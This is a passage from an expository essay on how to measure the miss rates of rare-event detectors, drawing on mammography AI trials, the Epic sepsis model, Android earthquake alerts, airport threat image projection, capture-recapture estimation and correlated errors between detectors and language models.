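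The German results also strengthen the concern about overdiagnosis. Detection of cancers confined to the milk ducts rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, with a confidence interval that includes no change. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up data, covering cancers diagnosed between screenings and later screening rounds, to clarify whether overdiagnosis occurred.

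Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled five non-randomised studies, including the German one, and found a 22% gain in detection. Three randomised or paired trials averaged a 13% gain, with an interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain. Ciurescu and colleagues note that confounding would produce this pattern. But the randomised MASAI trial found a larger gain than either average, so confounding may not explain the difference.

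### How large a trial has to be

The size of a non-inferiority trial depends on how many missed events it will observe. Suppose the two practices are equally good and the investigators want an 80% chance of passing with a 95% confidence interval. For a margin M, where 1.2 means 20% worse, each group must produce about

15.7 / (ln M)²

missed events. This comes to 472 per group for a margin of 20%, 96 for a margin of 50% and 33 if the investigators would tolerate a doubling. Dividing by the rate of missed events gives the number of participants in each group, and the table shows the total for both groups.

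| Missed events under the old practice | 20% worse tolerated | 50% worse tolerated | Twice as bad tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 per 1,000 (MASAI) | 540,000 | 110,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 9.4 million | 1.9 million | 650,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 94 million | 19 million | 6.5 million |
| 1 per million | 940 million | 190 million | 65 million |

The relevant rate is the rate of missed events, which is lower than the base rate. If an event affects 1 person in 100,000 and the old practice misses a tenth of cases, the rate of missed events is 1 in 1,000,000, so the last row applies.

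MASAI's planners calculated that they needed 100,000 women for a margin of 20%. But at the interval cancer rates observed, a trial of this size would have had a little under a one in four chance of passing if the two practices were equally good. MASAI passed because the AI group did better than the control group. A British trial may be large enough to show equality. It is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

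A trial needs far fewer participants if the new detector is clearly better. If the new practice halves the number of misses, the trial needs only about 31 missed events in the control group to show that the new practice is not 20% worse. With one missed event per 10,000 people, that takes about 610,000 participants instead of 9.4 million.

Randomised trials comparing similar detectors therefore become impractical once misses are rarer than about one per 10,000 participants, unless the investigators accept a wide margin or use an outcome more common than the one they care about. For detectors that monitor places, the participants are regions. Suppose a country has 200 similar wildfire regions, each with one missed serious fire every ten years, and assigns half of them to a new detector. It could rule out a doubling of misses in a little over three years, but ruling out a 20% increase would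 take 47 years. Fires that cluster in the same windstorm would lengthen both periods. Cascadia is one region with one great earthquake every few centuries, so no such trial is possible there.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often adopt detectors without such a comparison. Hundreds of hospitals used a model supplied by Epic, an American hospital records software company, to score inpatients for their risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test of the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

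Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. The figure in Michigan was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in how the two evaluations defined sepsis may explain part of the gap. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a recall of 33%, and 88% of the flagged stays were false alarms.

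Even a recall of 33% overstates what the model added to existing practice, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it flagged. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely treatment, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each patient an alert could have helped. This figure comes closest to measuring the model's benefit over existing practice, and neither recall nor the ranking measure shows it. Sánchez notes that the hospital had not detected the model's weakness in routine use. Doctors and nurses see alerts one at a time, and each can seem reasonable on its own.

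Frequent false alarms also lead people to respond less, which is called alarm fatigue. If a detector has recall r and staff act on a share a of its true alarms, the detector and staff together have a recall of r × a. With the Michigan recall of 33%, staff who acted on half of the true alarms would catch about 16% of sepsis cases through the model. The Michigan study counted alerts but did not measure how staff responded to them, so it shows that the conditions for alarm fatigue existed but not how severe it was.

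Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3.5 million American breast screenings, in which 77% of women returned for later screening after a correct negative result. After a false alarm that led to an early repeat examination, 61% returned, and after two false alarms in a row, 56% did. They also cite a study in which women who did not return after a false alarm had about three times the odds of an interval cancer compared with those who did. Women who do not return may differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that a false alarm can contribute to a miss years later.

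### What has changed, and why local tests are still needed

Results from later tests of Epic's first model varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published ranking scores from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models, for sepsis and other outcomes, performed worse in independent tests than in the company's own.

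Epic released a second version in November 2022. Dutta and colleagues explain that the first version applied the same fixed formula everywhere, while each hospital trains the second on its own patients. The second version performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found ranking scores between 82% and 92%. Precision was still low and the number of alerts still high. The study advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some alerts. Silencing repeated alerts for a patient whom doctors are already treating does little harm, but raising the threshold to reduce alerts lowers recall.

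Local training makes assurance harder, because each hospital now has a different detector. A good result in one health system is evidence about the training method, but only indirect evidence about a model trained elsewhere. Breast screening software has a milder form of this problem. When the British team installed Google's AI at 12 sites, the incoming mammograms differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to change. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a developer that sets the threshold separately for each screening centre, using 10,000 local cases.

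Setting a threshold this way controls the number of women called back, which a centre can count within weeks, but it does not test recall. At MASAI's rate of about seven known cancers per 1,000 women, 10,000 cases contain around 70 cancers, and the centre would have to wait two years for the interval cancers among them to appear. With 70 cancers, it could estimate a recall of 75% only to within about ten percentage points either way. Sepsis is common enough for one large hospital to estimate recall much more precisely, and the 2,552 cases in Michigan give an estimate within about two points. For events as rare as great fires or earthquakes, a local test can set the number of alarms but gives almost no information about how many events the detector misses.

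## Replays, simulations and smaller events as stand-ins

Testers who cannot wait for great fires or earthquakes use stand-ins, which are events that happen more often or that testers can produce themselves. They can run thousands of these through a detector, which largely solves the shortage of test cases. But they must then argue that success on the stand-ins carries over to the target event, and earthquakes have severely tested that argument.

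### What each kind of stand-in can show

| Stand-in | How testers get it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Feed recordings of a past event through the detector at their original speed | The detector's response to real signals | Events unlike any on record, and the effects of the detector's own alarms |
| Simulation | Calculate the signals from a model of the event | The response to events that nobody has recorded | Anything the modellers did not know or include |
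| Staged test | Produce a harmless version, or slip a known case into live work | Whether equipment and staff respond under working conditions | The full danger, and the ingenuity of real opponents |
| Milder event | Wait for a smaller real one | The performance of the whole live system | Whatever changes with size |

Developers of AI behaviour monitors also stage tests, for instance with artificial examples of deception. All four kinds of stand-in test whether a detector misses events, but they provide little evidence about false alarms on days without one, such as ShakeAlert's alert for a Nevada earthquake that did not happen.

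According to the stand-in argument, a detector that catches nearly all stand-ins will also catch nearly all target events. This follows only if the stand-ins share the features the detector uses, its performance does not drop sharply as events become more severe, and the developers did not tune it on the test events.

More testing cannot make up for doubt about these premises. Suppose a wildfire detector catches 99% of small fires, and an assessor is 80% confident that this result carries over to firestorms. If it doesn't carry over, the detector might miss every firestorm. The assessor can therefore count on only a 79.2% chance (0.8 × 0.99) that the detector will catch the next firestorm. Proving a recall of 99.9% on small fires would take ten times as many tests and raise this figure only to 79.9%.

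### Why small earthquakes can mislead

Each whole-unit increase in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy. A magnitude 5 earthquake breaks its fault in about a second, while a magnitude 9 can take several minutes. Most warning systems estimate the size from the first few seconds of the P waves, the fast, fairly weak waves that arrive before the damaging shaking. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024) point out in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* that a warning for a large earthquake has to go out before the earthquake has reached its final size. A small earthquake can therefore be a good stand-in for the beginning of a great one, but not for the rest of it.

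Seismologists call the resulting error saturation, meaning that the magnitude estimate stops rising while the earthquake is still growing. Japan's first alert for the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 came 8.6 seconds after the start and underestimated the magnitude by 1.8 units. The final alert, after almost two minutes, was still 0.9 units too low. Ruhl, Melgar and colleagues (2019) cite these figures in *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints on Earthquake Early Warning* as a reason to add satellite positioning data, which do not saturate in the same way.

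To test this, Ruhl and colleagues assembled 32 earthquakes with magnitudes from 6.0 to 9.0, two of them entirely simulated. They replayed the recordings through a seismic warning system closely related to the one in ShakeAlert, with and without a second program that uses satellite data. For a fairly low level of shaking, adding the satellite data raised the share of true positive alerts from 12.3% to 44.4% and the median warning time from 16 to 50 seconds. The comparison is fair even if these earthquakes are not typical, because both versions ran on the same ones.

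The absolute figures are less certain. Some earthquakes had few recordings, and the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010 had data from only seven seismic stations. The set contains only six real earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. If a system detected all six, the calculation for clean records would support a recall of at least 61%.

Simulation can add larger events and expose faults that no recording would. Ruhl and colleagues describe an earlier test with a simulated magnitude 8.7 earthquake off Cascadia. The seismic system first placed the earthquake offshore at about magnitude 8, then moved it inland and lowered the estimate to about 7. This result is useful even if the simulation is imperfect, because it shows a specific way the system can fail. Success in the same simulation would be weaker evidence, since the simulated signals might lack whatever causes trouble in a real earthquake.

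### A model tested without the largest earthquake

*The Transformer Earthquake Alerting Model* (Münchmeyer, Bindi and colleagues, 2021) tested the severity premise directly. Its neural network, TEAM, takes in ground motion from a changing set of stations and predicts the probability of each level of shaking at any location. It issues a warning if the probability of exceeding a chosen level passes a threshold. The researchers used 13,512 earthquakes in Japan from 1997 to 2018, training the model on the earlier years and testing it on the later ones. TEAM outperformed two established methods at every level of shaking.

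This split put the Tohoku earthquake in the training data, so the test could not show how TEAM would handle an earthquake far larger than any it had trained on. The researchers therefore trained another version without any data from 2011 and tested it on that year. For strong shaking, its recall was lower and its precision higher than in the first test, as expected from a model that predicts too little shaking. In the Tohoku earthquake, TEAM and both rival methods underestimated the strength and extent of the shaking, even 20 seconds after the first waves arrived. TEAM raised no false alarms in that earthquake. A simpler method, which warns a place once stations near it record strong shaking, gave the most correct warnings but little notice.

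TEAM's overall score, the area under the precision–recall curve, nevertheless went up. It summarises performance across all alert thresholds and all of the year's earthquakes. Anyone who looked only at this score would have concluded that the model performed well on the 2011 earthquakes.

Münchmeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. The largest part of the fault movement began about 20 seconds after the start, and TEAM uses at most 25 seconds of data. Leaving 2011 out of the training data also left fewer examples of very strong shaking. TEAM's training already repeats large earthquakes, so one of magnitude 8 appears about three times as often as one of magnitude 5, but this adds no new examples.

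Adding large Japanese earthquakes to the training data helped TEAM in Italy. The largest earthquake in the Italian training data had a magnitude of 6.1, and the largest in the test data 6.5. Münchmeyer and colleagues first trained TEAM on Japanese and Italian data together, then continued with the Italian data and 77 shallow, onshore Japanese earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.2. At high levels of shaking, this improved the F1 score by more than 20 points compared with training on Italian data alone. TEAM became somewhat overconfident about the strongest shaking, perhaps because of the added Japanese data. This approach would not work for Tohoku, because almost no earthquakes of that size have been recorded anywhere. For those, the researchers suggest training on simulations instead.

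Later researchers have followed this suggestion, including the team that proposed the satellite data filter for ShakeAlert. That team tested on real recordings, which is important because a model trained and tested on the same simulator can score well by learning the simulator's quirks. But the team's main case study, Ridgecrest, was far smaller than Tohoku. *Real-Time Earthquake Magnitude Classification from Initial P-Waves* (2026) still lists saturation in strong earthquakes and a lack of large ones in training data among the field's problems. In *SeisMamba*, Yeo, Higgins and colleagues (2026) held out whole regions in an experiment with data from Chile and Taiwan and found that their model still performed usefully in regions it had not seen. This supports using the model in a new place, which is a different challenge from handling a much larger earthquake.

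Other fields could copy the experiment with 2011. A fire agency could train a detector only on fires below a certain size, test it on larger ones, and see whether recall falls the further the fires exceed that size. If recall held steady, the severity premise would be more credible, although the agency would still have to extrapolate to fires larger than any on record.

### The failed warnings in Turkey

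*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system, which uses phones as sensors. Phones that are plugged in and stationary report sudden shaking to a server. The server combines many reports to estimate an earthquake's location and magnitude, and sends alerts if the magnitude is above 4.5. Where it predicts moderate or stronger shaking, it sends a Take Action alert, which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on phones in Do Not Disturb mode. Where it predicts weak shaking, it sends a Be Aware alert, which looks like an ordinary notification.

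On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey. Another, of magnitude 7.5, followed later that day, and together they killed more than 55,000 people. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's warning system was running but estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. An earthquake of magnitude 4.9 releases less than a 20,000th of the energy of one of magnitude 7.8.

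About ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have had a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but the system sent 469, a recall of about 0.005% at this alert level. It sent half a million people the quieter Be Aware alert, but most would have been asleep, and only the louder Take Action alert would have woken them. For the second earthquake, it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that the system's magnitude estimate for that earthquake rose only from 6.1 to 6.3.

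The BBC's reporters spent months asking people across the affected area whether they had received a Take Action alert before the shaking, and found nobody who had. This was in effect a crude audit sample, because the reporters questioned people regardless of whether the system had alerted them. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well", and published its analysis of the failure more than two years after the earthquake.

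According to Neowin, the flaws Google found were that the algorithm followed an earthquake for only 10 seconds and that some phones in the network were noisy and reported late. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake can keep growing for more than a minute. Most of the earthquakes the system had processed were smaller, and their faults stop moving well before 10 seconds, so thousands of successful detections of them could not have revealed this limit.

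Finazzi and colleagues studied a separate smartphone network that was running that morning and could give up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking, so the failure was not inherent in using phones.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Android system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years, with magnitudes up to 7.8 in Turkey. The system detected the Turkey earthquake but missed almost all of the shaking strong enough to require a Take Action alert, so whether the earthquake counts as a miss depends on how the target event is defined.

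### What a replay proves after a repair

Google's engineers extended the 10-second limit to 30 seconds and became more selective about which phones to use. They also stopped Be Aware alerts from making phones vibrate, because the vibration interfered with the measurements. When they replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake through the revised algorithm, it generated ten million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts.

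The replay is good evidence that the engineers had found real faults and that the repair works on the earthquake that exposed them. The repair had to pass this test to be worth anything, but passing is weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform in the next great earthquake, because the engineers changed it in response to this one. If they had kept adjusting it until the replay succeeded, success would have been certain no matter how well the changes worked on other earthquakes.

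Even without that problem, one earthquake is very little evidence. By the calculation for clean records, a single success supports only the claim that recall is at least 5%, and only if the event played no part in developing or tuning the detector.

The repaired algorithm was still slow to estimate the earthquake's full magnitude. Neowin reports that in the replay its estimate was 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and reached 7.4 only after 24 seconds. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so by then they would have passed everybody within about 80 kilometres. Some of those people would have received an alert based on an earlier, lower estimate, but others would have been warned too late.

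Replays also omit the effects of new alerts on the phones that serve as the system's sensors. The recordings from 2023 come from phones that received the old alerts, and people pick up their phones when an alert arrives. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that this movement may have contributed to an error in 2025, when the system estimated the first aftershock of another Turkish earthquake at magnitude 4.1 while other agencies reported between 4.7 and 5.9. A replay of one recorded earthquake cannot show what phones would record after tens of millions of new alerts.

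In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) ran the 2023 earthquakes through the seismic algorithm that ShakeAlert uses and included the delays in delivering alerts, which a test of the algorithm alone would omit.

Google could get stronger evidence by freezing the revised algorithm and then replaying large earthquakes that its engineers had not examined. It could use simulated earthquakes for sizes that phones have never recorded. It should also replay thousands of ordinary earthquakes to check that the algorithm has not started to overestimate them.

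### Why a lower median error does not settle the matter

In *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Stogaitis (2025) reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. This is a gain for most earthquakes, but a median can stay the same however large the worst errors are.

Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Of 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, about as many as the system has issued alerts for, only about two would reach 7.5. If the system underestimated both by three units, the median error would still be 0.25, and the average error would rise by only about 0.003.

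The figure also describes the first magnitude estimate, while the largest alert area depends on the highest one. A low estimate may be unavoidable in the first seconds of a great earthquake, so the important measure is how quickly the estimate rises. A more informative report would give the share of people warned in time for each magnitude range and the number of earthquakes in that range, even if the top range contained only two.

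### Who was missed in Marmara and Venezuela

On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara shook Istanbul. Mousavi and colleagues, most of them Google employees, scored the system's performance by dividing the region into cells about 20 kilometres across and comparing the alerts for each cell with the shaking there. They counted everyone who lived in the cell, whether or not they owned an Android phone.

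| | Be Aware alerts | Take Action alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Level of shaking | Weak or stronger | Moderate or stronger |
| People in cells alerted in time | About 36 million (90%) | Practically none |
| People in cells not alerted | 9% | 99% of about 8 million |

The remaining 1% of the eight million, about 117,000 people, lived where a Take Action alert arrived, but 7 to 18 seconds after the moderate shaking began. The system had already sent most of the eight million a Be Aware alert. Many people noticed it in the middle of the day, but Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that it would have woken few people at night.

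The system's final magnitude estimate was 6.04, 0.16 too low. Mousavi and colleagues say this underestimate caused the missed Take Action alerts by making the alert area too small to reach the places on land where moderate shaking occurred. An error smaller than the median error Stogaitis reports was therefore enough to make the system miss nearly everyone at the more urgent alert level.

Scoring by area includes people the system missed, which makes it much more useful than asking only people who received alerts. However, the labels for weak shaking partly depend on the detector, because some come from a survey that Google shows to people searching for earthquake news in areas where its system has detected an earthquake. Mousavi and colleagues also warn against generalising from one successful event. They call magnitude 6.2 a "sweet spot" because it is large enough to trigger widespread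 alerts but small enough to avoid saturation.

The survey attached to the alerts was more favorable, with 92% of 67,056 respondents calling the alert useful. Only people who received an alert could answer, so this figure doesn't reflect how many people the system missed. After the 2023 earthquake, a survey of this kind could have reached at most 469 of the ten million people who should have received a Take Action alert.

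Other sources include a few of the people who were missed. A separate US Geological Survey questionnaire received 55 responses about the Marmara earthquake, with 8.7% reporting no alert. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 511 posts on the social network X and found 35 complaints about the system. Four were about too little warning, and the rest came from people who had expected an alert and received none. Because people choose whether to post, these sources can prove that misses happened but not how common they were.

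Two larger earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. The News International's *How Android phones warned users seconds before Venezuela's earthquake* (2026) put the early death toll at at least 164. Venezuela has no national warning system, and according to The Yeshiva World's *How Google's Android Earthquake Alert System Warned Millions Before Venezuela's Deadly Quake*, the Android system alerted about 11.4 million users. Many of them shared videos in which an alert sounds before the shaking starts. Mousavi, interviewed in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, calls such videos some of the most robust evidence that the system worked as expected.

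The videos prove that some people received a useful warning from a system that had failed in earthquakes of similar size three years earlier. This is the best kind of evidence that the repair carries over to new events, because the engineers could not have tuned the system on future earthquakes. But the videos of alerts leave out people who never received one. To estimate recall, Google would need to know how many people experienced strong shaking and how many of them were sent a Take Action alert before the shaking arrived. The magnitude estimates matter too. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes screenshots of an alert that gave a magnitude of 6.2 at a distance of about 212 miles. This may have been an early estimate that the system later raised. If it was the final one, the system underestimated even the smaller earthquake by a full unit.

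### Inserted test cases at airports

Airports test their baggage screeners with stand-ins every day. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, so software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. The screener learns immediately whether they caught the inserted threat, and the airport records the share caught, or hit rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate and let them return only after they pass a test.

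Inserted cases also counteract people's tendency to miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searching X-ray images found a smaller share of the threats when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When threats were rare, they looked at fewer objects in each image, decided sooner that nothing was there, and became less willing to report a threat, though they also raised fewer false alarms. Doctors who read mammograms face the same problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened. A laboratory test in which half the cases are positive will therefore tend to overstate the share of positive cases a reviewer catches at work.

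The effect matters for automated detectors too, because people usually review their alarms. If 1% of alarms are real, adding five test cases to every 100 alarms would raise the share of targets in the queue to nearly 6%. The test cases would also let an organisation measure the reviewer's miss rate, which it needs to calculate the combined recall of the detector and its staff.

The hit rate is a fair measure of recall only if the inserted threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images from its machines, with at least 12 screeners per image. After correcting for the extra misses they had deliberately included, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others were technically convincing but implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse,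 where no attacker would leave it. Of the images showing loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those showing a bag.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of inserted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. If the screeners caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the other 66% of images would be about 82%. That figure covers only the weapons in the image library, and a real attacker may hide something that is not in it.

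The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on inserted threats also do better on a separate certification test. An airport can therefore use it to decide who needs training, even if the airport can't tell how many real bombs its staff would miss. Inserted images can't be used to test the X-ray machine, because the software adds the threat after the machine has scanned the bag. Somebody has to put a realistic sample through the machine to find out whether it would show a new kind of explosive clearly.

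## What a second detector can show

Stand-in events test a detector on cases that its testers chose. A second detector watching the same area can catch some of the real events the first one missed and provide evidence about those misses. Both uses depend on how often the two detectors miss the same events, which people seldom know.

### Counting events that nobody saw

To estimate the size of an animal population, biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch another batch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning: the tagged share of the later batch should roughly equal the share of the whole population that the biologists tagged. This method, capture-recapture, also works for detectors. If cameras find A fires, a satellite finds B, and M fires are on both lists, then

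M / B = A / N, and so N = A × B / M,

where N is the total number of fires. The share M / B is also the estimated recall of the cameras. The figures used earlier to introduce latent class models, A = 80, B = 60 and M = 48, again give a total of 100 fires and a camera recall of 80%.

With these numbers, chance alone makes the total uncertain by about eight fires either way. With fewer events, the estimate is nearly useless. If the cameras find four fires and the satellite three, the estimated total is four when the lists share three fires, six when they share two, and twelve when they share one. When they share none, the formula divides by zero. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a standard variant by Chapman, (A + 1)(B + 1) / (M + 1) − 1, which returns 19 in that case, though that estimate may not be informative.

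*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists the assumptions of the simple method: the population stays the same between the two catches, every member is equally easy to catch, the catches are independent, and no member is mistaken for another. Fires most obviously violate the second assumption, since large ones are easier to detect from anywhere.

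### Which way the estimate errs

Suppose there were also 50 small fires that neither the cameras nor the satellite could detect. A, B and M stay the same, so the estimate is still 100 fires and a recall of 80%. But there were actually 150 fires, and the cameras caught 53% of them. Collecting more years of the same data would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

A milder version of the problem arises when the same events are easy for both detectors to catch. For example, each detector might catch 90% of large fires and 30% of small ones, independently of the other within each size.

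| | True number | Cameras | Satellite | Both | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fires | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Small fires | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 100 |
| All fires, counted together | 200 | 120 | 120 | 90 | 160 |

Estimating recall for all the fires together gives 75%, but the true recall is 60%. Events that are easy for both detectors increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high. Estimating each fire size separately removes the error in this example, but no way of splitting the fires can account for those that neither detector can detect.

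Other faults push the estimate the opposite way, making recall look worse than it is. If cameras work best by day and the satellite by night, the lists overlap too little. The overlap also shrinks if a clerk fails to match two records of the same fire. Losing eight of the 48 matches raises the estimated total from 100 to 120. Uncorrected false alarms inflate the total too, and adding 20 of them to the satellite's list raises it from 100 to 133.

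An assessor who can't establish that two detectors are independent can still calculate how much dependence would make a recall claim false. Of the 60 fires the satellite detected, the cameras caught 48 and missed 12, odds of 4 to 1. If the detectors are independent, the odds were also 4 to 1 among the fires the satellite missed. The cameras caught 32 of those, so they would have missed 8, and their recall would be 80%. But the assessor can't tell from the two lists what the odds were among the fires the satellite missed. If they were 2 to 1, the cameras missed 16 and their recall is 74%. If they were 0.8 to 1, the cameras missed 40 and their recall is 61%.

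### A trial in which the true count was known

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on the logs of AI agents. Programs replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger counted every action, so the true total was known. One log came from the programs that sent the requests and another from the servers that received them. Theodoro shut down both logs' relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. A third record came from the final state of the environment, which showed about 60% of the actions and did not depend on the relays.

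With only the two logs, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. The logs had both lost about 56 actions per run, and the estimate recovered fewer than two of them. Comparing the combined logs with the final state instead, the interval contained the true count in 269 runs. (Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs for technical faults. Counting all of them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

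The better result depended on the outages hitting visible and invisible actions about equally. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that the final state could not show. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%. The intervals were barely wider than before, and nothing in the output indicated the failure.

For wildfires, the nearest equivalent to the final state may be a survey of burn scars after the fire season. Smoke and broken communications on the day of a fire do not affect the survey, but it may miss small fires that leave no lasting scar.

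### Two detectors as protection

An agency can also run both detectors and respond when either raises an alarm. If each detector misses 10% of fires and the misses are independent, the pair misses 1% of fires. If half of each detector's misses are shared, the pair misses 5%. If all are shared, the pair misses 10%, and the second detector catches no additional fires.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For error rates p and q, and a correlation c between the errors,

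joint error rate = p × q + c × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q)).

The table applies it to two detectors with equal miss rates.

| Miss rate of each detector | Both miss, c = 0 | Both miss, c = 0.1 | Both miss, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

A weak correlation between two detectors' misses matters most when the detectors are good. If each misses 0.1% of events, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses about 100 times as common as independence would predict. At that correlation, adding a second detector with the same miss rate as the first cannot reduce misses by more than a factor of ten, whatever that rate is.

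Assuming that two detectors miss fires independently greatly reduces the testing needed to claim a low joint miss rate. Catching 29 fires out of 29 shows, with 95% confidence, that a detector misses no more than 10%. If two detectors both do this, multiplying their limits suggests a joint miss rate of no more than 1%, which would take 299 fires to show directly. Without the assumption, the 29 fires support a joint limit of only 10%, so the tenfold reduction comes entirely from assuming independence.

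Responding when either detector raises an alarm nearly doubles false alarms if the two detectors raise them on different cases. Requiring both alarms reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each detector independently misses 10% of events, requiring both alarms misses 19%.

### Why separately built systems miss the same events

Engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is not enough. In terms of fires, imagine all the detectors that different teams might build to one specification, and let d be the share of them that would miss a particular fire. For that fire, two detectors chosen at random both miss with probability d². Averaging over all fires gives

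joint miss rate = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The variance is zero only if every fire is equally hard. Otherwise, the detectors fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams share no ideas or code. When one detector misses a fire, the fire was probably a hard one, so another detector is more likely to miss it too.

Suppose that 5% of detectors miss any given easy fire, 55% miss any given hard one, and a tenth of fires are hard. The average miss rate is then 10%, and two detectors chosen at random both miss 3.25% of fires on average. Capture-recapture would estimate each detector's recall at 92.5%, fairly close to the true 90%, but would estimate that both miss only about 0.5% of fires, a sixth of the true figure. The method can therefore be tolerable for measuring one detector's recall and still badly overstate the protection that two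 provide.

More detectors do not necessarily help if the agency responds only when a majority of them report a fire. Since most detectors miss each hard fire, a very large panel would miss nearly all of the hard fires and almost none of the easy ones. Its miss rate would be 10%, the same as a single detector's.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to systems built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The covariance between the two kinds of difficulty then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the fires that are hard for cameras are easy for the satellite and vice versa, the joint miss rate in the example falls to 0.75%, which is lower than if the two detectors missed fires independently. This favours combining different physical signals, such as smoke and heat, over training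 another model on the same images.

The theory gives averages over detectors that might have been built, but an agency has to assess the two it owns. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concluded that diversity usually brings some gain in reliability, but that independence cannot be assumed and the actual dependence is hard to assess.

### Correlated errors between learned models

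Recent measurements on language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. For detectors that either raise an alarm or don't, however, what matters is how often both are wrong together, which these figures don't measure.

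*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models make the same errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the correction used earlier for clustered fires, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because the test deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted any departure from the majority of 100 people as an error. However, difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. People may therefore be poor judges of which cases a group of models will all get wrong.

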